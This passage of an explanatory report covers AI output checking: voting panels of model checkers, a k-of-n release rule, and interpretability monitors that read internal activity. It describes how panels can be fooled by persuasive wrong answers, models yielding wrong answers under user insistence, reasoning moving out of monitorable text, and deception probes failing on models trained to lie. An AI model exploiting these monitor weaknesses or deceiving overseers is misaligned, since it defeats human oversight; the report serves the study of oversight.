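With independent checkers, a larger panel catches more errors and raises hardly any false alarms. With correlated checkers, the false-alarm rate under majority voting can't fall below 11.2% (0.56 × 20%), however large the panel. Out of 990 right answers, a panel of fifteen independent checkers would wrongly flag about 4, while a panel of fifteen correlated checkers would wrongly flag about 113.

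Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested a k-of-n rule for releasing answers. A model writes an answer, n checkers vote on it, and the software requests new answers until one gets at least k approvals. On one maths problem, GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong answer 62% of the time when the user insisted on one. With six copies of the same model as checkers, 15.6% of the released answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. Watts and Sokol say they required four approvals, but their predictions match their formula only if they required three.

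Watts and Sokol predicted this failure rate in two ways. The simpler method assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to fool a checker, and the other uses a separate approval rate for each answer in a sample. The predictions, 15.5% and 17.2%, were both close to the measured rate. But the methods diverge when extrapolated to one failure in a trillion, a rate nobody could test directly. An answer that reliable would cost about 50 times as much as an unchecked one by the simpler method, and about 109 times as much by the other.

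Adding checkers can even make the check less reliable. If the checkers approve one persuasive wrong answer more often than any right one, a stricter vote will make the wrong answer more likely to win. Watts and Sokol's guarantee holds only if this never happens, and they acknowledge that nobody can rule it out when the number of possible answers is enormous. Adding a test program or a human reviewer to the panel would reduce this risk.

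### Reading the model's activity instead of asking

A developer can also bypass the self-report by reading the model's internal activity. This could close part of the capability gap, because the activity sometimes contains information missing from the report. Simple readouts recovered the right count from models that had given the wrong one, and a classifier could find an altered sentence long before the model had learned to identify it.

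The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that as models become more capable, they may do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These changes could weaken detectors that rely on written reasoning.

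Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. But Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and a complete account of how a model works has been hard to obtain.

One problem is that readings of a model's internal activity can be noisy. The Jacobian lens, for example, lists the concepts a model appears to be representing partway through its computation. Researchers build it by averaging measurements from many positions in a text, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions were noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts the model's activity into groups, largely discards the groups that give poor results, and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably,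 though they describe the work as preliminary. A monitor that relies on a noisy readout could raise a false alarm about a concept that played no part in the model's answer, but a filter that is too strict could remove evidence of a real violation.

The deception probes' poor results on models trained to lie showed that a readout also needs its own threshold and its own test on cases where the truth is known.

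Even a perfect readout of a model's internal activity would depend on what the model knows. If the model misunderstood a rule, its internal activity would probably reflect that misunderstanding, and the readout would show no sign that the model knew it had broken the rule. To catch the violation, the operator has to compare the model's actions with the rule.
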